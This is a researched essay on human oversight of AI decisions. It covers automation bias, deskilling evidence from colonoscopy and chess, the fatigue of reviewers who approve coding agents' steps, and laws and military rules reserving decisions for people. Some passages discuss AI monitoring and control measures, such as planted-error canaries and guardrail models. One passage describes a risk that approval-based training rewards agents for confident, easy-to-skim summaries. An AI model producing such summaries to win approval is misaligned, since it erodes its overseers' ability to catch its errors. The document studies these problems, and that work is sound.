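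The insurer would also rather have no program than one that works a quarter of the time, even if the program were free, because the effort it discourages is worth more than the answers it finds. For the same reason, a principal may prefer a program that is less reliable than it could be, and Athey and colleagues describe two that are made worse on purpose. An "unreliable AI" has the final say but finds fewer answers than it could, so that the employee keeps working. An "antagonistic AI" advises an employee who has the final say, and it makes some proposals so unwelcome to her that she works to avoid having to accept them. Making a program worse to motivate someone sacrifices some of its value, however. In the model, the insurer can also increase the adjuster's effort by paying her more for settlements she has worked out herself, which raises *b*.

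The basic model leaves out the most common worry about AI advice, that the program will confidently give a wrong answer. In the model, the program either finds the best answer or gives none, so the adjuster's effort only supplies missing answers and never catches errors. The model also assumes that her ability stays the same however little she uses it.

### Who feels responsible for the work

This model also leaves out blame, but a person who feels less responsible for an error has less reason to look for it. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a label could have this effect. They gave 813 human-resources and finance managers 20 minutes to review up to five documents with built-in errors, either job descriptions or budgets. The managers read that the drafts came from an AI tool they had used, from an "AI employee" called ALEX-3, or from a human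 employee called Alex. The documents were the same under every label.

On average, the label made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. The effects appeared only among managers whose organisations already list AI agents on their organisation charts. In the survey from which Wiles and colleagues drew their participants, 23% of 1,261 managers said their organisations did this.

| Managers with AI agents on the chart | "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" |
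|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in finding errors (0 to 1) | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Asked for another review when this could cost them money | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | −9 points |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI | 19% | +8 points |

The accuracy score, which combines the share of errors a manager found with the share of her flags that were right, fell by about 16%. The "human employee" label caused no comparable drop. Asking for another review may have been sensible, since the experiment rewarded managers for doing so when they had found fewer than half of the errors, but it meant someone else had to do the checking. An employer can't discipline ALEX-3, so nobody is accountable for the part of the responsibility that a manager assigns to it. Wiles and colleagues suggest naming a person who is accountable for each agent's work.

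This evidence is only suggestive, and it comes from a preliminary draft. If 23% of the 813 managers belonged to the subgroup, only about 60 of them saw each label. The descriptions also differed in how long ALEX-3 and the tool had been in use. ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, whereas the manager had only "recently started using" the tool, so managers may have trusted ALEX-3 more because of its longer record. Alex had also been there for six months without the same effect, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. Organisations with AI on their charts tend to be larger and are more often in technology or finance, though Wiles and colleagues found that neither size nor industry reproduced the pattern.

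### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation can also erode skill. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise her argument, the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their sense of what is going on, which leaves them least prepared to intervene when it matters most. The cases left to them are also rare and unusual ones, which demand the most skill.

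Some of the most direct evidence on whether AI has this effect comes from colonoscopy. Endoscopists, the doctors who perform it, look for adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Their *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. In a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, programs that mark suspicious tissue on the screen raised this rate by about eight percentage points.

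Four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on or off according to the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The same 19 endoscopists performed both sets. They had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

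The doctors' unassisted adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points), or 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000 examinations. Advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063. The study therefore doesn't show that the doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths, but these were too rare for a precise comparison.

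The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so something else that changed that winter could explain the fall. The patients' median age also dropped from 62 to 59, and the share of men rose from 38% to 45%. Younger people have fewer adenomas and men have more, so these changes would have opposite effects on detection, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) warns that other differences between the patients probably remain. She also notes that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the instrument. That figure would have helped show whether they were trying less or had become less able.

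Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades, so a change of habit seems more likely. Zhou cites an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less across the screen when a detection program was running. A doctor who is used to waiting for the program's marker may keep scanning less when the program is off.

If using AI widely makes doctors worse at unassisted examinations, trials that compare assisted with unassisted examinations may overstate the AI's benefit. In the extreme case, if the unassisted doctors in every trial had lost six points, the eight-point gain would shrink to two. Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility of overstatement, but Zhou considers it hard to support without knowing whether the unassisted doctors in each trial had used AI before.

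Later evidence is more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm the type of growth.

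| | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using the AI than before. The less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of their gain, but this apparent benefit disappears after adjustment for differences between the patients. Of the 13 doctors, six got worse, five got better and two stayed the same, which is roughly what chance would produce.

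These results don't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced group, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The AI hadn't improved this group's detection, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the study, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains why the two studies' results differ. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may be temporary. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), makes this less certain. It followed a hospital that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline over three years, even though AI remained in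 use in the others. However, doctors could have improved for other reasons in that time, offsetting a loss of skill. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent.

### Chess and Go players who trained with machines

Practising with machines has made people better at playing games without them. Shops in Western Europe began to sell chess computers in 1977, but players in the Soviet Union had almost no access to them until 1989. Gaessler and Piezunka's *Training with AI* uses this gap to compare tournament results in the two regions between 1970 and 2000. Access to chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points on average, which made them about 3% more likely to beat a previously equal opponent. Western players pulled ahead after 1977, and the difference disappeared after 1989.

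That figure covers everyone who could have bought a chess computer, so the effect on those who used one was probably larger. Two patterns support the idea that practice with the machines caused the gain. It was concentrated among players weaker than the best computer on sale, and it was larger in countries with fewer chess events per player, where human opponents were harder to find. A second measure, the quality of individual moves, also showed a gain, but it was not statistically significant.

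Players with access to chess computers did become worse at one skill, turning an opponent's blunder into a win. Gaessler and Piezunka attribute this to players getting less practice at exploiting sudden mistakes, which people make when they lose concentration but computers don't.

Go players also seem to have learned from machines. Minkyu Shin and colleagues reported in 2023 that professionals made better moves, and more moves nobody had tried before, after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The researchers used a Go program to grade the moves, so some of the improvement could come from players memorising what such programs recommend.

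Perhaps chess and Go players keep their skill because they must still perform unaided. A chess player who has only copied an engine's moves will struggle without it in a tournament. The colonoscopy studies don't fit this explanation well. The Polish doctors still worked unaided on some days, and detection fell in those examinations, so having to work unaided is not enough to preserve performance. The Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss after a whole phase with AI, so a period of assisted work doesn't always damage performance.

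Feedback may matter more. A chess player who overlooks a threat loses the game and can find the mistake afterward with an engine, whereas an endoscopist who overlooks an adenoma may never find out because the bowel looked healthy. This would fit Berger and colleagues' finding that people seem to work better with AI when they learn which answers were right. Timing may also matter, since chess players consult engines before and after a game and so don't get used to having help during play. To separate these explanations, researchers could give some endoscopists who use AI regular days without it, give others the same days plus a second examiner who reports what they missed, and compare both groups with endoscopists who never use AI.

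### Whether overseeing agents wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who reviews a coding agent has to know how to program, keep track of what the agent has done and notice when a step doesn't fit. Writing the code herself would exercise all of these abilities much more than approving it does. Reviewers, including experienced developers, also take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do or assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. People who learn their trade this way may never acquire the skill they need to supervise.

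Poor oversight could also make the agents worse. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on whether users approve of the results. A tired reviewer is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour such summaries, which make the next reviewer's job harder. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk but do not show that it has happened.

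The evidence that relying on AI does lasting damage is weaker than the conclusion drawn from it. In one experiment cited as support, people who wrote essays with a language model had less connectivity between brain regions, as measured by electrodes on the scalp. This may show only that people put less effort into an essay when a machine helps. The fall in detection within a single session of approving commands could also be due to fatigue, which rest could cure. The colonoscopy studies come closer to testing for lasting loss, but their results conflict.

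Mitchell and colleagues argue against assuming that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They say that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent's user has to authorise a step in a long plan already under way. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. This is a good reason not to count on people adapting, but it doesn't show that they won't.

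Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for developers and employers, but don't test them. Some make the reviewer think before she approves, for example by having her record her own decision before seeing the agent's or say what evidence would change her mind. They acknowledge early evidence that people dislike designs that reduce over-reliance. Recording a decision first also doesn't fully protect a person's judgment. In Noti and Chen's experiment, constant advice made even people's first estimates more like the algorithm's.

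Employers could also try to preserve skill through practice, by having people regularly do the task without AI or rotating them between assisted and unassisted work. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy, in which people supervised an automated task in a flight simulator. After doing the task by hand for ten minutes, they noticed more of the automation's failures. This finding supports using short breaks from automation to restore attention, but a simulator session can't show whether they preserve skill over years. The Polish result suggests that alternating between assisted and unassisted days may not be enough.

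An employer could also plant known errors, or *canaries*, in an agent's work and see whether the reviewer catches them. Anthropic's test with a planted dangerous command shows that this can measure how well a group reviews, but it is much less informative about one person. The detection rate in that test was about 17% early in a session and 5% late in a long one. At those rates, a fresh reviewer would miss ten canaries in a row about 16% of the time, and a tired one about 60% of the time. If an employer retrained everyone who missed ten in a row, many of them would be people who had been at their most alert.

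Planted errors, or canaries, may be more useful as an incentive. A reviewer gains little by looking closely if a real error turns up only once in 1,000 actions. But if her employer plants an error in every 50 actions and rewards her for finding it, she has a reason to look closely and may catch real errors too. This resembles the deliberately unreliable machine of Athey and colleagues, except that planted errors do no harm when she misses them.

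Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, shorter shifts and an end to targets that reward approving as much as possible. These changes don't depend on reviewers noticing that they are tired. They propose tracking how long people spend on each review and how often they disagree with the agent, but warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge staff. Tracking could also make the review times less reliable, since a reviewer who knows she is being timed can leave a request open for another minute without reading it.

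## Laws and rules that reserve decisions for people

An employer who suspects that reviewers are approving work unread can shorten their shifts or plant errors for them to find, but legislators have to define the person's task in advance. If a law requires only that a person be present, that person may sign without reviewing anything. Most current rules require more than presence, and they differ mainly in whether the person must make the decision or only be able to change it.

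### When a credit score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

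An organisation can therefore comply either by involving a person in the decision, so that Article 22 doesn't apply, or by automating the decision under one of the exceptions and having someone available to reconsider it. The article doesn't specify how much involvement is enough. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities asked for more than a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An insurance adjuster who can change any payment but sees only the program's summary would meet only the first requirement.

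The leading case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. It outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret, and added that its clients made the actual decisions.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan in almost all cases. The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the scoring company, SCHUFA, would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank generally could not because it didn't have the information.

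This comes close to making real authority a legal test. The banks had the formal right to ignore the score, but the result depends on a factual finding about how they used it (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A bank that checked payslips and lent to a fifth of applicants with low scores would have a much better argument that the score was only advice.

The ruling applies less clearly to an insurer that runs its own program. The judges stressed that the case involved three parties, whereas an insurer can be made to explain a program it controls. A court would probably ask instead whether the adjuster did enough for the decision not to be "solely" automated. A high rate of agreement between the adjuster and the program can't settle that by itself.

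In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that companies could use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. Companies would find it easier to justify letting AI decide alone, but customers could still ask for a person to intervene afterwards.

### Meaningful involvement in British law

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" further, but ministers can specify by regulation what does and doesn't qualify. These provisions took effect in February 2026.

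The Act also reverses the EU's default. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions without involving a person, unless they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the people affected about the decision, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result.

An organisation that fails the British test therefore has to provide these safeguards, but it usually doesn't need an exception that permits the decision. This may encourage honesty, since an insurer has less reason to employ an adjuster as a formality if it can automate openly. But it relies more on the customer to realise that something went wrong and object.

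### What the EU AI Act expects of an overseer

While the GDPR protects the person a decision affects, Article 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with the person who oversees the AI system. It requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include programs that score people's credit, assess their eligibility for public benefits and price their health insurance. The table shows what this could mean for a loan officer.

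| What Article 14 requires the overseer to be able to do | Example for a loan officer |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice malfunctions | Know that the program has seen few self-employed borrowers |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Know that she may accept a score too readily |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know what chance of default a score of 620 represents |
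| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Lend to someone with a low score |
| Stop the system safely | Suspend scoring until someone repairs a data fault |

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A bank that merely gave an untrained clerk an override button would not comply. But Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors the overseer must catch. Its provision on automation bias is probably the weakest, because an overseer can know about the bias and still not know which scores are wrong.

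The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities where this would be disproportionate. If each person independently misses 40% of false matches, both miss 16%. The second check helps less if both people are likely to make the same mistake, for example because they are looking at the same blurred photograph.

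The list of high-risk uses covers life and health insurance but not home insurance, so a program that assesses a claim for a flooded kitchen would normally fall outside it. The 2024 text also exempts some programs that only do preparatory work for a decision, unless they profile people. Without the profiling condition, a credit agency could have repeated SCHUFA's argument that it only prepares a decision that someone else makes.

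None of these duties applied to high-risk systems in December 2026. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them through amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for systems embedded in products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act containing Article 14. Until the duties apply, a loan officer's protection against a badly designed program comes mostly from other laws and from her employer.

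### Denials of medical care

Several US states allow only clinicians to decide to refuse coverage for treatment. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, forbids health insurers to let AI deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may decide that care is unnecessary, and must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

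Other states describe the task differently. A 2025 Texas law forbids using an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly". Read strictly, the law might even forbid an automated recommendation to refuse if the reviewer relies on it. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to personally review each denial made on medical grounds. The director must exercise independent judgment and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

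These details matter because clinicians were already signing insurers' decisions before the laws existed. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 decisions take 100 hours, whereas reading each file for ten minutes would have taken 50,000 hours. Cigna disputed the account and said the system sped up payment for common procedures and was used after patients had received care.

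A law that only required a doctor to sign denials would have allowed this. California's version would make it hard to defend, since nobody can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds. But a regulator would need the insurer's time records to discover a similar practice, because a doctor's signature on a denial doesn't show whether the doctor reviewed the case properly.

The laws let insurers approve care automatically, which makes sense if a wrongful refusal does more harm than an unnecessary payment. This also reduces the workload for clinicians, who have to review only proposed refusals. But the laws have limited reach, because federal law exempts employers who pay for their workers' care themselves from most state insurance rules, and most Americans with insurance through work are covered by such employers.

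### Human judgment over weapons

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every target. In a 2018 paper for international talks, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term and argued that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. A commander can exercise some of this judgment before launch, when deciding where and when to use a weapon.

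The directive distinguishes weapons by what they leave to the operator. A semi-autonomous weapon, which Tan roughly equates with a human in the loop, engages only targets an operator has selected. The operator can select a specific group, such as one formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. An operator-supervised weapon, which Tan roughly equates with a human on the loop, selects and attacks targets by itself. The operator must be able to stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which makes a timely veto a legal requirement. The directive also allows autonomous weapons without such supervision.

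Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. At the second review, they must verify that the controls, training and procedures "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate judgment. The armed services must also certify that operators have the necessary training. These rules require more evidence about the human part of the system than Article 14 does.

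But the requirement for senior review has exceptions. It doesn't cover operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles by attacking equipment, such as incoming missiles, during a sudden or overwhelming attack. A Patriot battery that fires automatically at missiles would probably qualify. This exception is understandable, since the defenders may die if they wait, but it applies when an operator has the least time for judgment. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

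Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for keeping the 2012 version's ambiguous phrase about human judgment. The directive's scope is also uncertain, because it covers only weapon systems. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. Otherwise, a program such as Maven could strongly influence a strike while only the missile or aircraft has to meet the directive's requirements.

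On June 5, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews. It is not publicly clear whether the department met that deadline. The memorandum aims to speed up the military's adoption of AI and doesn't mention human judgment. It holds commanders responsible and requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed. A system could meet that definition without anyone approving individual attacks.

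Congress may write its own version into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on June 10. The bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, end an attack and take manual control. The system would have to record how it selected targets, and the department would collect data on failures and near misses.

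These records could help investigators determine whether an operator had the information and time to refuse. But the Pentagon's testing office faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. Without enough staff, it could not run the tests required to show that the weapons work under realistic conditions.

There is still no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that a growing number of states and campaign groups want regulation or a ban. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution that encouraged further talks, and three voted against it. The main negotiations take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where states had until the end of 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement. The talks work by consensus, so a few military powers can block an agreement that most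 countries support. Texts discussed there call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but even if states agreed on this wording, they would still argue over what each context requires.

### Nuclear launch

Governments have been more willing to promise human control over nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use them. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Senate committee's draft would prohibit AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it would not ban using AI to choose nuclear targets.

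The American commitment of 2022 is broader than the other two because it also covers the information that reaches the president. A leader who has perhaps ten minutes to respond to a reported attack can't investigate how a program identified the missiles, so the warning may determine her decision even though she keeps the formal right to refuse.

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles and ground radar had detected nothing. The system had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected by clouds for launches. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, but he assessed the system's warning and reported to the people who did. A promise to reserve only the launch decision for people would allow a government to automate his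 job.

### How often officials overrode the program

Some public agencies have recorded how often officials used their right to disagree with a program. In 2014 Poland began sorting unemployed people into three groups based on their answers to 24 scored interview questions. The group determined what help a person could get, and people in the third group could get very little. The program calculated the group, but a job centre counsellor could change it.

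According to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, counsellors changed fewer than one in 100 profiling results. The explanations included a lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the program was objective. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the government should have set up the profiling by statute rather than ministerial regulation, and the government abandoned the system the following year.

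An override rate puts an upper limit on how many errors people corrected, though it doesn't show whether the overrides were right. If the Polish program put even one person in ten in the wrong group, the counsellors corrected fewer than a tenth of its mistakes. So few overrides could reflect careful checking only if the program was right more than 99% of the time, which is hard to believe of a short questionnaire. However, counsellors asked the questions and entered the answers, so they may have influenced some results before the program calculated them.

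Spain's VioGén system helps police assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the program assigns a risk level that guides how much protection the woman gets. Officers can raise this level but not lower it. The Eticas Foundation, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, found in 2022 that officers kept the program's risk level in 95% of cases.

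The one-way rule is sensible if underestimating danger is the worse error. It also makes the 5% easier to interpret, since every override added protection. If the program underestimated the risk in one case in 20, officers could have corrected every such error, but if it did so in one case in five, they corrected at most a quarter. The New York Times reported in 2024 on a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, 55 of whom it had rated at low or negligible risk. The review shows that officers failed to correct some serious underestimates. It can't be used to calculate the program's error rate, because it didn't include the many women with low scores whom nobody attacked.

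The two agencies' figures resemble the German court's finding that banks almost always refused applicants with low scores. Under the standard the Court of Justice based on that finding, a Polish jobseeker would have had a strong argument that the program made the decision. The Spanish case is less clear, because officers used their authority in one case in 20 and always in the same direction.

### Green's critique

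Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that rules like these can do harm. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 policies and identifies two problems. First, the policies expect people to notice and correct an algorithm's errors, but people mostly can't. Second, the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because they can point to the person who will supposedly catch the errors.

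The second problem is that oversight can lead an agency to adopt a program it would otherwise reject, even if the oversight does no direct damage. Suppose a program wrongly refuses benefits to 8% of applicants. An agency's managers would reject it if it were fully automated, but they approve it once they add a caseworker who can override it, expecting her to catch most of these errors. If she catches a tenth, the agency still wrongly refuses 7.2% of applicants, a rate it might not have accepted if anyone had measured it.

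Green also warns that oversight rules shift blame from the people who chose the program to the person who used it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a system they barely control. After the fatal crash in Tempe, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Safety investigators had faulted both her inattention and the company's safety culture.

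The evidence on Green's first problem is mixed. The results for the bail judges and the testers who reviewed an agent's commands support his view, but the child-welfare screeners in Pennsylvania caught most of the faulty scores. The evidence better supports the claim that legislators shouldn't assume oversight works than the claim that people can't do it.

### Giving the person a narrower job

One response is to define the person's job better. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish several reasons for including a person. That person may be there to correct errors, keep a service running when the machine fails, slow down a process, treat those affected with respect or take responsibility. They argue that lawmakers should choose the role deliberately and then provide what it requires. For example, someone who corrects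 errors needs independent information, and someone who keeps a service running needs regular practice.

Reviewing decisions only on request is a narrower job than reviewing all of them, and it may be easier to do well. Suppose a program makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 wrong. If half of the people it wronged object, along with 2% of the others, the reviewer receives 440 files, 250 of which contain a mistake. If she reviewed all 10,000 decisions, she would have to be more than 19 times as likely to correct a wrong decision as to overturn a right one to improve accuracy. If she reviewed only the contested files, she could improve accuracy even if she were slightly more likely to overturn a right decision than to correct a wrong one. She would also have more time for each file, and the applicant may supply facts that the program lacked.

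This is an argument for the rights to respond and contest in EU and British law. But those rights don't help the other 250 people in the example, who may not know they have been wronged or may be too ill or busy to object. For decisions such as medical denials, where delay can cause harm, a later review is a poor substitute for getting the first decision right.

### Testing oversight before deployment

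Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives could then review the justification and evidence. To gather that evidence, an agency could run a trial with its own caseworkers, real time limits and files in which it knows the algorithm is wrong. If caseworkers' true detection rate were 60%, a trial with 100 such errors would usually measure it to within ten percentage points, which is precise enough to expose oversight that catches only 14%.

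The agency would have to repeat the test even after a good result, because caseworkers may try harder during a trial, and both their attention and the program can change later. The agency should also measure how well caseworkers do without the program. Otherwise, Green's standard could block an algorithm with imperfect oversight and leave in place people who make more mistakes, as most of the bail judges did.

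### An accountable person

Human authority can also be defended for reasons other than accuracy. Someone who loses a benefit or goes to jail may reasonably want a person to hear her side, give reasons and answer for the result, and a program can't be fired or taken to court. On this view, an official who is no more accurate than the program can still be worth having, although the public should know if this makes decisions less accurate.

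This argument is persuasive for decisions that express a community's judgment of someone, such as a criminal sentence. It is weaker for sorting routine payments, where most people would probably prefer a fast and correct answer. It also fails if the accountable person has no real control. A caseworker with 40 seconds for each file can't give reasons of her own, so holding her responsible mainly protects whoever set the pace. It would be fairer to hold responsible a senior official who can see the program's error rates, hire more caseworkers and switch the program off.

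## Which uses stay advisory and which move to autonomous action

Most uses of AI fall outside the laws that reserve decisions for people, so developers and users choose how much to delegate. When the most familiar examples were route planners and chess engines, researchers were already arguing about whether AI should only give advice.

### The argument over AI that only advises

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised a group that studied the dangers of advanced AI for overlooking the difference between tools and agents. *Tools versus agents*, a post on LessWrong, quotes his definitions. Both kinds of AI calculate which action would best achieve a goal. A tool then presents the result in a form people can use, with the likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. Another post, *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity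 Institute Objection 2*, quotes his example of a tool, Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could.

*Tools versus agents* illustrates the safety argument for tools with an AI that has to prevent human suffering and finds two plans, killing everyone or curing every disease. An agent might carry out the first, while a tool would list both and a person would choose the second.

This works only if the person can tell a good plan from a bad one by its description. A driver usually can, because a route fits on a screen and a wrong turn adds only a few minutes. A plan to cure every disease could have thousands of steps, and a harmful plan might look harmless in summary. Karnofsky's argument also depends on people continuing to use the AI as a tool once it works well.

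Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues that advisory AIs won't stay advisory, because agents are more useful and learn better. They are more useful mostly because they are faster. Suppose a program takes one minute to recommend an action and a person takes nine minutes to review it. Making the program ten times as fast reduces the total from 10 minutes to 9.1. Removing the person as well reduces it to six seconds. As programs get faster, human review accounts for a larger share of the delay. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for human input.

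Delay is a reason to remove the person from a decision only if the harm from waiting outweighs the benefit of their review. A correspondence chess player, for example, loses little by spending an afternoon on a move.

Branwen's other reason is that a system learns more if it can choose what to look at, which data to learn from and which experiments to run. Language models are a partial counterexample, since much of their knowledge comes from predicting text in a fixed dataset, though developers then improve them with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for actions that succeed. But a system that learned by acting can still be used purely for advice, as correspondence chess players can do with Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself.

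Developers did build agents, as Branwen expected, but many can also work as tools. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents the features of agents already in use, assigns Claude Code a range of autonomy levels. In plan mode it resembles a simple chatbot, and with automatic approval it can take many steps by itself. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision rather than an inevitable result of capability. That is true of any one product, but a developer may lose customers by offering less autonomy than its competitors.

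In 2025, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues revived the idea of AI as a tool by proposing a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own and no means of acting. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions and attach a probability to each answer. Besides helping scientists, the system could serve as a guardrail for agents by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause serious harm and blocking it if the probability is too high.

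The proposal assumes that developers can make such a system highly capable without giving it goals, which nobody has yet shown. The guardrail would also need extremely good estimates, because serious harm is rare. Suppose one action in 10,000 is seriously harmful, and the guardrail blocks 99% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. It would then block about 100 harmless actions for every harmful one. People who could override the guardrail would soon expect every block to be a mistake, but without an override, a system meant only to make predictions would have the final say on blocked actions.

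The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people can stay in control even if AI acts by itself. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they predict that people will spend more of their work telling AI what to do and supervising it, much as factory workers moved from making things by hand to running machines. They count audits, limits on what a system can access and automatic shut-offs as supervision. They also expect market pressure to help, because AI that a business can't control is too unreliable to be worth much.

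Work seems to be shifting toward autonomous action at companies that adopted AI early. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Staff have begun building tools to monitor their agents, and hiring managers now give more weight to judgment and less to technical skill. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising people's roles.

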